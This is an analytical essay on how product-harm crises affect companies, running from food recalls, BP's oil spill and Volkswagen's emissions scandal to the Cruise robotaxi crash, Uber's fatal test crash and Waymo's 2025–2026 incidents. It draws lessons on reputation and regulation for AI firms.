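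Households that had bought a brand heavily or recently before the recall went back to it sooner, although the effect of past loyalty faded with time. Competitors' advertising delayed their return to both brands. Kraft's own advertising brought people back faster, but Eta's had no detectable effect. Cleeren, Dekimpe and Helsen took this difference as evidence that a strong brand protects its owner in a crisis. They may be right, but Kraft's own-name product was also the one that had not been contaminated, and we can't tell from a single recall which of the two explains the difference.

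### Blame, publicity and prior expectations

Experiments can separate them better, though the crises are imaginary. Dawar and Pillutla (2000), in *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity*, combined two laboratory experiments with a field survey and found that people interpret a company's response to a crisis based on what they already expected of it. People give a trusted company the benefit of the doubt when its response is ambiguous, but see the same response from a less trusted company as evasion.

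*Rising From the Ashes* (Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe, 2012) examined 60 cases in which a brand fully recalled at least one variety of a product in Britain or the Netherlands between 2000 and 2007. The faults ranged from salmonella in Cadbury chocolate and glass in baby food to bursting bottles and missing allergy warnings. For each case, the study compared households' purchases in the year before and the year after the recall, and counted the national newspapers that had reported it. All 17 British papers searched reported Cadbury's recall, while only one reported Bacardi Breezer's bursting bottles.

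Cleeren and colleagues found no evidence that brands lost more business when their recalls received more press coverage. They estimated that going from no newspaper coverage to coverage in every newspaper probably changed a brand's share of its buyers' purchases by at most five or six percentage points in either direction. They also detected no difference between recalls for faulty contents, labels and packaging. The sample of sixty cases was too small to rule out moderate differences, and it included no disaster with many deaths. Still, the results give little support to the idea that shoppers punish a company in proportion to the danger or the amount of coverage.

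Publicity may even help a company recover. Extra advertising worked better after widely reported recalls, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Perhaps people remember a brand's name longer than they remember why it was in the news.

Whether a brand publicly accepted responsibility mattered more. About a fifth did. Accepting responsibility did not measurably reduce sales by itself, but it removed about 85% of the benefit of extra advertising and made customers more sensitive to price. Companies nevertheless tended to advertise more when they were at fault, even though advertising helped them least then. These drawbacks of accepting responsibility also give a company a reason to blame a supplier if it plausibly can.

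The most loyal households reduced their purchases the most, which seems to contradict the peanut butter study. Cleeren and her co-authors suggested that loyal customers feel betrayed. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic, because a household that bought only the recalled brand can't increase that brand's share of its purchases, and a household that bought none of it can't buy less.

### BP's petrol stations

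Salmonella threatens the people who eat the product. Polinsky and Shavell's pizza parlour example suggests that buyers won't care when the harm falls on third parties instead. BP's 2010 oil spill is a good test of that prediction because it didn't make the petrol at BP's stations any worse. That April, an explosion sank the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked into the sea.

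Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that drivers punished BP only mildly for the spill. They compared BP stations with other stations in postal areas where BP had none, using about 5,500 stations in total across the eastern and central United States. Changes across the whole petrol market would affect both groups, so they attributed the extra change at BP stations to the spill.

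In May 2010, the first full month of the spill, BP stations' prices fell by 2.9 cents per gallon relative to other stations' prices, or up to 18% of a typical station's mark-up of 16.3 cents. Over the five months until BP permanently sealed the well, BP stations' relative prices fell by an average of 1.1 cents and their sales by 4.2%. Sales fell most in June, by 7.5%. Prices recovered once BP had sealed the well, but sales were still below normal in the last months of 2010, when the data end. Barrage and colleagues could measure sales only to drivers who paid with a company fuel card, and other drivers may have reacted differently.

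This financial punishment was small. For a station that normally sells 100,000 gallons a month, a price fall of 1.1 cents a gallon and a 4.2% drop in sales would cost about $1,700 a month, or $9,000 over five months. Ten thousand such stations would together lose less than $100 million, while BP later agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case alone. Independent owners also ran most of BP's American stations, so much of the loss fell on people who had nothing to do with the drilling.

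BP's earlier advertising softened even this reaction. From 2000 to 2008 the company ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", and surveys ranked BP the greenest of the big oil companies. After the spill, prices fell less at BP stations in cities where the company had advertised more. In cities with little advertising, BP's share of petrol stations later fell by about 6%, apparently because some owners switched to other brands.

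To account for the possibility that BP advertised most where people already liked it, Barrage and her co-authors used the number of elections for mayor, governor and senator that each city held during BP's advertising campaign. Political advertisements crowd out commercial ones, and the law fixes election dates years in advance, so some cities saw less of BP's advertising for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the company. The protective effect remained, and it was strongest in areas with many hybrid cars and members of environmental groups, where one might have expected residents to be angriest.

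This is a problem for Klein and Leffler's idea of a brand as collateral. If customers forgive a well-regarded firm more easily, part of the brand's value survives the scandal and no longer deters carelessness. An official commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, so the campaign was protecting a company that was at fault. A firm in BP's position can reduce its expected losses from a spill by spending money on safer wells or on telling people that it cares about the sea, but only safer wells make a spill less likely. An AI company that advertises itself as more responsible than its rivals has the same choice.

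### Rivals can gain or lose

An incident can also help or hurt the firm's rivals, an effect called a spillover. Sanitarium, the main competitor to Kraft and Eta, raised its weekly advertising to 36 times the earlier level, told shoppers that it roasted its own peanuts, and tripled its sales while the other brands were off the shelves. Over the following three years it sold nearly 50% more per week than before the recall, though it might have grown somewhat anyway. But even at its peak, Sanitarium's extra sales at the chain that Van Heerde and colleagues studied came to less than a third of what Kraft and Eta had been selling there.

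In 2007 American regulators announced a long series of toy recalls, many because of lead paint. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found that Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys were about 25% below earlier years even for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. When a manufacturer recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall disproportionately. Parents seem to have avoided a kind of toy more than they avoided a company, so other firms' recalls hurt manufacturers with clean records.

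Germany's carmakers had a similar experience after September 2015, when American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimated that the scandal lowered the value American buyers placed on other German manufacturers' cars by an average of $2,057 per vehicle and cut annual sales of those cars by 34.6%. An earlier version of the paper estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. These figures depend on an estimate of what the carmakers would have sold without the scandal, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

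In the earlier version, Bachmann and colleagues also found that most of the fall came from damage to the reputation that German carmakers share. Buyers' move away from diesel deepened the fall, and customers who left Volkswagen for another German brand offset only part of it. Suspicion of other German carmakers had some basis. In 2020 Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions.

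Rivals seem to gain when customers can see why the problem is confined to one firm, and to lose when other firms might share the cause. Sanitarium could tell customers that it did its own roasting, but a BMW dealer had no equally simple way to show that the software in its cars wasn't rigged. The recalls in Britain and the Netherlands fit this pattern, because households bought more of the product category overall when the affected brand accepted the blame.

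### How people generalize from one AI failure

AI looks more like cars than peanut butter in this respect. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on mistakes in government services, such as deciding who receives benefits. Participants learned that either an algorithm or a person had made a mistake, then judged how likely a different algorithm or person was to fail. They generalized more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. The paper traces this to a belief that AI systems resemble each other more than people do.

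This belief is often reasonable for chatbots, because developers train them in similar ways on overlapping data, and many products with different names run on the same underlying model. However, the participants were judging public services, which citizens usually can't choose between, and they weren't spending their own money. Someone who has used two chatbots every day for a year may be able to tell them apart. The experiments make a shared reputation plausible for AI firms, but they don't measure how many customers a careful firm would lose after a careless rival's scandal.

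### Free-riding and mutual policing

A shared reputation weakens each firm's reason to be careful but gives it a reason to care how its rivals behave. Suppose five AI firms of equal size serve a market, and a scandal at one of them destroys $500 million of profit. The culprit bears the whole loss if customers blame only that firm, but each firm loses $100 million if customers distrust all five equally. In the second case, the culprit has only a fifth as much reason to prevent the scandal. The other four together lose $400 million, so they would gain from spending anything up to that amount to prevent it.

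Sharing a reputation also makes honesty less profitable for careful firms. Klein and Leffler's threshold for cheating, 21 times a firm's yearly profit from trust at a 5% interest rate, assumes that only the firm itself can destroy that trust. Now add a yearly probability h that some rival's scandal wipes out trust in the entire industry. The multiple becomes

(1 + r)/(r + h)

If h is also 5%, the multiple falls from 21 to 10.5, so a firm that expects to lose its reputation through someone else's mistake has half as much to protect.

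Whether rivals respond by policing each other depends on whether they can observe one another and punish carelessness. America's nuclear operators did both. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, so the accident was a near miss for public health, but it badly damaged confidence in nuclear power everywhere. Before the end of the year the country's electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants.

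In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) described how it worked. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant and grade it. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses those with poor grades in front of the people whose opinion they value most. The insurer that the companies jointly own also takes the grades into account. After staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were found sleeping on duty, the institute's criticism helped to force out the top managers of the company that ran the plant.

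American plants became more reliable over the next two decades. The institute's contribution is hard to measure because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time. The commission also gave the institute more influence, since it could shut down a plant that ignored its peers, as it did with Peach Bottom in 1987. Most electricity companies also had regional monopolies then, so a company that helped its neighbour run a safer reactor did not lose customers to it.

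AI developers share the nuclear operators' problem but lack most of these advantages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers what an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry, and treats the damage to its shared reputation as a collective action problem, in which each firm's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. It links this to the "unilateralist's curse," in which any one of several firms can go ahead alone, so the one that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. On this view, free-riding better describes how the most advanced AI firms behave.

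That seems right for now. The small number of firms should make it easier for them to watch each other, but they compete for the same users, and an inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in insurance. Trout's preferred remedy would still recreate part of the nuclear arrangement through a specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that covers catastrophic risks and so gives each firm a financial stake in the others' care. Trout doubts that the developers would set one up unless the government required them to buy the insurance.

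## Why did one crash end Cruise's robotaxi business?

Kraft and BP lost some business for a while and then carried on. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, stopped its service less than four weeks after a crash that injured one pedestrian, and never resumed it. Cruise is a strong example of how a single notorious failure can ruin a consumer AI firm, though its customers had very little to do with its ruin.

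In 2022 Cruise became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services, let it expand there (*Resolution TL-19145*, 2023). Cruise then had nearly 4,000 employees and a public target of $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

### The crash and what officials saw of it

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), an unknown driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

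The engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported that the car's software had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car. But the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, as the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but its software was at fault for the dragging.

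By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Company representatives met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol that day. The DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement. It learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise, however, insisted that it had shown the DMV the entire video, as Hull and Welch reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023).

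Both sides may have been sincere. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that Cruise's staff had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video at their meetings with officials, but bad internet connections had probably disrupted playback at three of them. The staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, so they never described it aloud.

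A bad connection can't explain everything, though. That same day, a Cruise employee told an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission by phone that the car had stopped immediately after the collision, according to the analyst's declaration (2023). Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and out of a second report eight days later. But Cruise had given NHTSA the full video before filing the first report, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, so a thorough cover-up seems unlikely.

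### Unsafe driving and misleading statements

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run a commercial service and to test cars without a driver. Cruise kept only its permit to test with a safety driver, who sits in the car and can take over. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the DMV's four legal grounds.

| Rule | Ground | Permit | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
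| 228.20(b)(6) | The cars' performance shows that they are not safe for the public | Commercial service | Driving |
| 228.20(b)(3) | The company misrepresented safety information | Commercial service | Misrepresentation |
| 227.42(b)(5) | An act or omission by the company makes its testing an unreasonable risk | Driverless testing | Could be either |
| 227.42(c) | People's safety requires immediate suspension | Driverless testing | Mainly driving |

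The DMV's only objection to the car's driving was that, after stopping, it moved off with a person underneath. This raised the risk of further injury, and the DMV thought it showed that Cruise's cars might not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians. The misrepresentation was that Cruise didn't mention this movement at the meeting the next day.

The two complaints overlap. The DMV objected to Cruise's silence partly because it couldn't judge whether the cars were safe without knowing what they had done. A regulator relies on companies to describe their own accidents, and one misleading description gives it reason to doubt the others.

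A permit suspension is a very different penalty from a fine. The DMV imposed the suspension 22 days after the crash, while the fines took between eight and fourteen months. The suspension had no set length and would last until Cruise satisfied the DMV that it had corrected the problems. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. It also took away Cruise's right to carry passengers without a driver, because state rules made that right depend on the DMV permit, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023).

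A fine can be roughly proportional to the harm done, but the cost of a suspension depends on what the company would have gained by operating, which isn't necessarily related to anyone's injuries.

### What Cruise lost

California's order didn't apply to the 200 or so cars that Cruise had in Austin, Houston and Phoenix. But Cruise halted driverless service everywhere within three days, saying it needed to rebuild public trust, and later stopped its supervised and manual driving too. Newsday reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November. The recall was a software update, so it probably cost far less than replacing parts in 950 ordinary cars.

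Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and co-founder Dan Kan then resigned in November, and nine more people, including senior managers, left in December. Cruise laid off about 900 employees, or 24% of its staff. GM put its own executives in charge and cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) is the fullest account of these events.

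Cruise had no public share price, but GM offered to buy the shares Cruise had given its employees. According to a former employee, the offer fell from around $25 per share at the end of 2023 to $11 or $12 in early 2024. This suggests that Cruise lost about half its value, though GM was the buyer and had just cut Cruise's budget, so its offer is a poor substitute for a market price.

Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had meant to mislead them. Luu, an engineer who summarized the report, thought the behaviour it condemned was normal for a technology company, and probably more open than at most of the big ones. If Luu is right, Cruise's mistake was to behave like a software company in an industry where companies need permits from regulators.

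The California Public Utilities Commission eventually fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Claims Journal (2024) described this as the maximum. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the commission asked why it shouldn't pay more. The commission also turned down calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024).

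NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise and required at least two years of regular reports and meetings. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years on condition of good behavior. The charge included an intent to impede or influence the investigation, which is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion.

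| Cost | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman | $8 million to $12 million | Her injuries |
| Utilities commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | False report |
| GM's restructuring charges for Cruise, 2023 and 2024 | $1.58 billion | Mainly write-downs, suppliers and severance |
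| GM's total spending on Cruise since 2016 | More than $10 billion | Building the business |

None of the three fines was for injuring anybody. They totaled $2.1 million, or about $1 for every $4,700 that GM had spent on Cruise. GM (2025) reported that Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, before restructuring charges, which is more than $7 million a day. The fines equaled about seven hours of losses at that rate, and the fines and settlement combined equaled less than two days.

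Cruise's losses fell to $1.7 billion in 2024, after it suspended the service, because a smaller company with its cars parked cost less to run. The suspension hurt Cruise by delaying it for more than a year while its main rival, Waymo, expanded.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and would use Cruise's engineers to develop driver assistance and self-driving technology for its own cars. GM (2024) expected this to save more than $1 billion a year.

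### The injury, the concealment and the losses

The injury alone doesn't explain the suspension very well. The DMV knew on 3 October that a driverless Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, but it let Cruise's cars keep driving for another three weeks. The DMV also had milder measures available. It had asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet in August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise had complied. Cruise had changed the faulty software by November, but it never got its driverless permits back.

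The DMV found out about the dragging during those three weeks. It learned of the worse injury and Cruise's silence about it at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff. GM had reason to welcome that conclusion, because it could replace a few managers much more easily than a technology that had cost it $10 billion. But the DMV listed misrepresentation as a separate ground, and all three fines were for what Cruise had reported or left out. The concealment probably turned a temporary problem into an open-ended suspension.

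But the legal trouble doesn't explain why GM gave up when it did, because that trouble was ending. By December 2024, Cruise had settled with the woman and with all three agencies that had fined it, the last of them less than four weeks earlier. It also had new managers and was testing cars again in several cities.

GM chief executive Mary Barra attributed the decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis to the time and expense of building the business in an increasingly competitive market. GM was spending about $2 billion a year on Cruise and had looked for outside investors, but finance chief Paul Jacobson said none of the options served its shareholders, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. Ford and Volkswagen had reached the same conclusion without a scandal in 2022, when they closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they jointly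 funded.

However, there is little sign that GM was ready to quit before the crash. On the day of the suspension, Barra told analysts about plans to launch in Tokyo. GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024. Jacobson said the company had been reconsidering its strategy "over the past year", so the review began around the time of the suspension or soon after. The crash seems to have made GM reconsider losses it had been willing to bear.

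A delay can end a business that is still losing money. Suppose that Cruise would become profitable in four years, that it would then be worth $10 billion, and that GM had to spend $2 billion a year until then. Ignoring interest, GM would spend $8 billion to get something worth $10 billion, so it should continue. If a crash delayed profitability by 18 months, GM would have to spend $11 billion, so it should stop.

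In this example, the crash cost GM $2 billion, the project's value to GM before the crash. The $10 billion GM had actually spent by then was gone with or without the crash, so it doesn't measure the punishment.

If Cruise had been only two years from making a profit, the same delay would have raised the bill from $4 billion to $7 billion. GM would have lost $3 billion and kept Cruise open. A company that survives an incident can therefore lose more from it than a company that closes. GM may have closed Cruise partly because it had so little left to lose by doing so.

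### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

Uber's crash five years earlier helps to separate these explanations, because it was fatal and Uber had little opportunity to conceal what happened. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The police released video from inside the car within days.

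The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

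The board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising safety drivers poorly, and for failing to guard against the boredom of watching a car drive itself. It traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture, and criticized Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber soon closed its operation there. But prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminally charging the company. In 2020, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had the least control over the system's design, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received probation.

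Uber was testing on public roads again by December 2018, this time in Pittsburgh. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) says that Uber never managed to regain trust. Investors, at least, seem to have trusted it again by April 2019, when Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber sold the unit to a start-up called Aurora in December 2020, at a reported value of about $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's rides, and the company was shedding businesses that lost money.

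A death did less immediate damage to Uber's programme than a non-fatal injury did to Cruise's. Cruise's concealment may explain some of the difference, but Cruise also had much more to interrupt, since it was carrying paying passengers while Uber was only running tests. Uber and GM, which owned Cruise, both eventually left the business because they no longer wanted to pay for it, Uber nearly three years after its crash and GM 14 months after Cruise's.

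Cruise had Uber's example to learn from, and it still expanded quickly. Some former employees told Mathews that the cars weren't ready and that Vogt was making decisions about deployment "on the fly at night", while another said the company had tested the cars thoroughly before the launch. One said Cruise was chasing an internal target of $150 million in annual revenue. They were speaking after the disaster, and most had lost their jobs. But if the critical accounts are even half right, the possibility of losing billions did not make Cruise cautious enough before the crash.

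### Who ended the business

The mechanism that Klein and Leffler described, in which buyers desert a firm that has cheated them, hardly had a chance to operate at Cruise. Riders had only three weeks to abandon the company before the DMV stopped the service, and Cruise depended far more on GM's money than on its customers' trust. It reported revenue of $102 million in 2023 against costs of $3.6 billion. GM offset about the same amount in its accounts as transactions within the group, so passengers' fares were probably a small part of that revenue.

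Business partners also did little in response. Honda, which planned to launch the Tokyo service with Cruise and GM, said the suspension did not affect its plans for the time being. Walmart's driverless deliveries in Phoenix ended because the cars were off the road.

Much of the hostility toward Cruise came from people who shared the streets with its cars. KQED reported that San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking traffic and buses, and that the Teamsters union was campaigning against driverless vehicles. The injured woman wasn't a customer. As in Polinsky and Shavell's pizza van example, customers had no strong reason to leave the company because it had hurt a pedestrian. The permit system gave bystanders protection they didn't get from the market.

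The DMV also confined most of the punishment to Cruise, the only company its order named. Waymo kept its permits and went on growing, although Reilly Brennan, a venture capitalist who invests in transport, told Hull and Welch that robotaxi companies' failures "are shared as a group". The concealment may have helped Waymo by giving officials a reason to distrust Cruise but not Waymo.

Ordinary shareholders' response to the crash is harder to assess. GM's shares fell below $30 for the first time in three years, but a six-week strike was also disrupting its factories, and Cruise was a small part of the company. Outside investors mattered more, because in 2024 they did not offer terms GM would accept, which left GM to pay for the delay alone.

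Regulators suspended Cruise's permits, and GM later closed the business. The fines were trivial, and customers' reactions were at most a minor cause. Under a more patient owner, Cruise might have waited out the suspension and resumed service. A company that needed no permit would not have faced a suspension.

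## Why have Waymo and Tesla kept growing after their incidents?

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs the same California permits that Cruise lost. Its cars have made some alarming mistakes, yet its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. They reached 500,000 by March 2026.

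Tesla makes electric cars and sells software that steers and brakes while the owner supervises. Crashes involving the software have killed some of its users and other road users. Tesla was worth about $30 billion in June 2016, when the public learned of the first such death in America, and about $1.6 trillion at its peak in December 2025. But its car sales fell in both 2024 and 2025.

### Waymo's incidents in 2025 and 2026

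| Date | What happened | Reported injuries | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2025 | Cars pass stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin | None | Two federal investigations, recall of 3,067 cars |
| 20 December 2025 | Cars stall during a San Francisco power cut | None | Brief halt to service, city hearing, software update |
| 23 January 2026 | Car hits a child in Santa Monica | One, minor | Two federal investigations |
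| April and May 2026 | Cars enter freeway construction zones 13 times | None | Temporary halt to freeway rides, recall of 3,871 cars |
| October and November 2026 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes 11 times, and one tries to pass police who are slowing traffic | None | California freeway ban, nationwide halt to freeway rides, two recalls |

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. After a software update in late summer 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on because their software wrongly calculated that the cars were in the way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo corrected the software in November and filed a recall in December. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus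 passing* (2025).

The correction didn't end the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations the agency knew of had happened afterwards, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Before the recall, Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, which would have cost it $3,600 at Austin's rate of $300 each.

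The power cut exposed a different weakness, Waymo's reliance on remote workers. Its software treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. They got through 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but so many asked for help at once that the workers fell behind. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, though it may have counted some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

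The cars that stalled during the power cut were mostly a nuisance. But *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) pointed out that hundreds of stalled cars could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. The power cut was therefore a near miss, an incident that did little damage but showed how a much worse one could happen.

In Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from between stopped cars near a school. The car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, and it braked before hitting her, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) gives the speed at impact as under 6 mph. Waymo reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration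 (NHTSA) the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been more careful so close to a school at drop-off time, but Waymo kept its permits.

### The freeway restriction

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service, began resuming it on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

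The same kind of failure happened again in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were driving slowly on Interstate 280 to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down, and a video of this spread widely, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three more Waymos entered closed lanes on 9 November.

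On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo said none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or injury. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It kept providing more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

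Waymo then filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected. The other is for entering closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The DMV will lift its restriction once Waymo proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but has given no timetable.

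The restriction makes some trips longer but doesn't affect most of the business. Waymo's published ride numbers are too rough to show whether passengers have reacted to any of this. It reported 500,000 rides a week in March and "over half a million" in November, which could mean steady growth or almost none. Reports in October that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars suggest it didn't expect to lose customers.

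### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo has published a comparison of its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026, and includes Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, or 841 fewer, which implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers.

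Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Deaths alone are even harder to compare, because American drivers are involved in only about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean about three over this distance.

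Independent research supports the general conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The 68% and 82% figures measure different things, since many reportable crashes injure nobody.

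Critics of Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers have focused on what it leaves out. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. An earlier edition of the comparison used human benchmarks for surface streets, so it can't show whether Waymo is safer on freeways, the only roads California has barred it from.

The comparison also counts only crashes. In March 2026 a Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. As The Verge Today (2026) explains, incidents like that rarely appear in the data that companies must report to the federal government, so Waymo's safety statistics also leave them out, and the 82% figure would be the same even if the delay caused a death.

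### Measured risk or alarming footage?

Regulators may have been reacting to striking images. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of a media report about one car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Human drivers pass school buses too. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. The car sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

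California's freeway order came five days after the traffic-break video. In its public explanation, the DMV did not estimate how Waymo's freeway risk compares with that of human drivers. People also drive into construction zones, and crashes there kill several hundred Americans a year. The order could even increase injuries if Waymo's passengers make their freeway trips with less careful human drivers instead.

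But footage can't explain the whole pattern. California did not restrict Waymo after the crash that injured a child near her school, although the story was alarming. The DMV said it issued the freeway order because of the construction zones, and that the filmed traffic break had contributed. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the DMV stressed that the incidents had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the ones in May. A fault that returns after a supposed fix is good evidence of danger, because the company evidently hasn't understood the cause.

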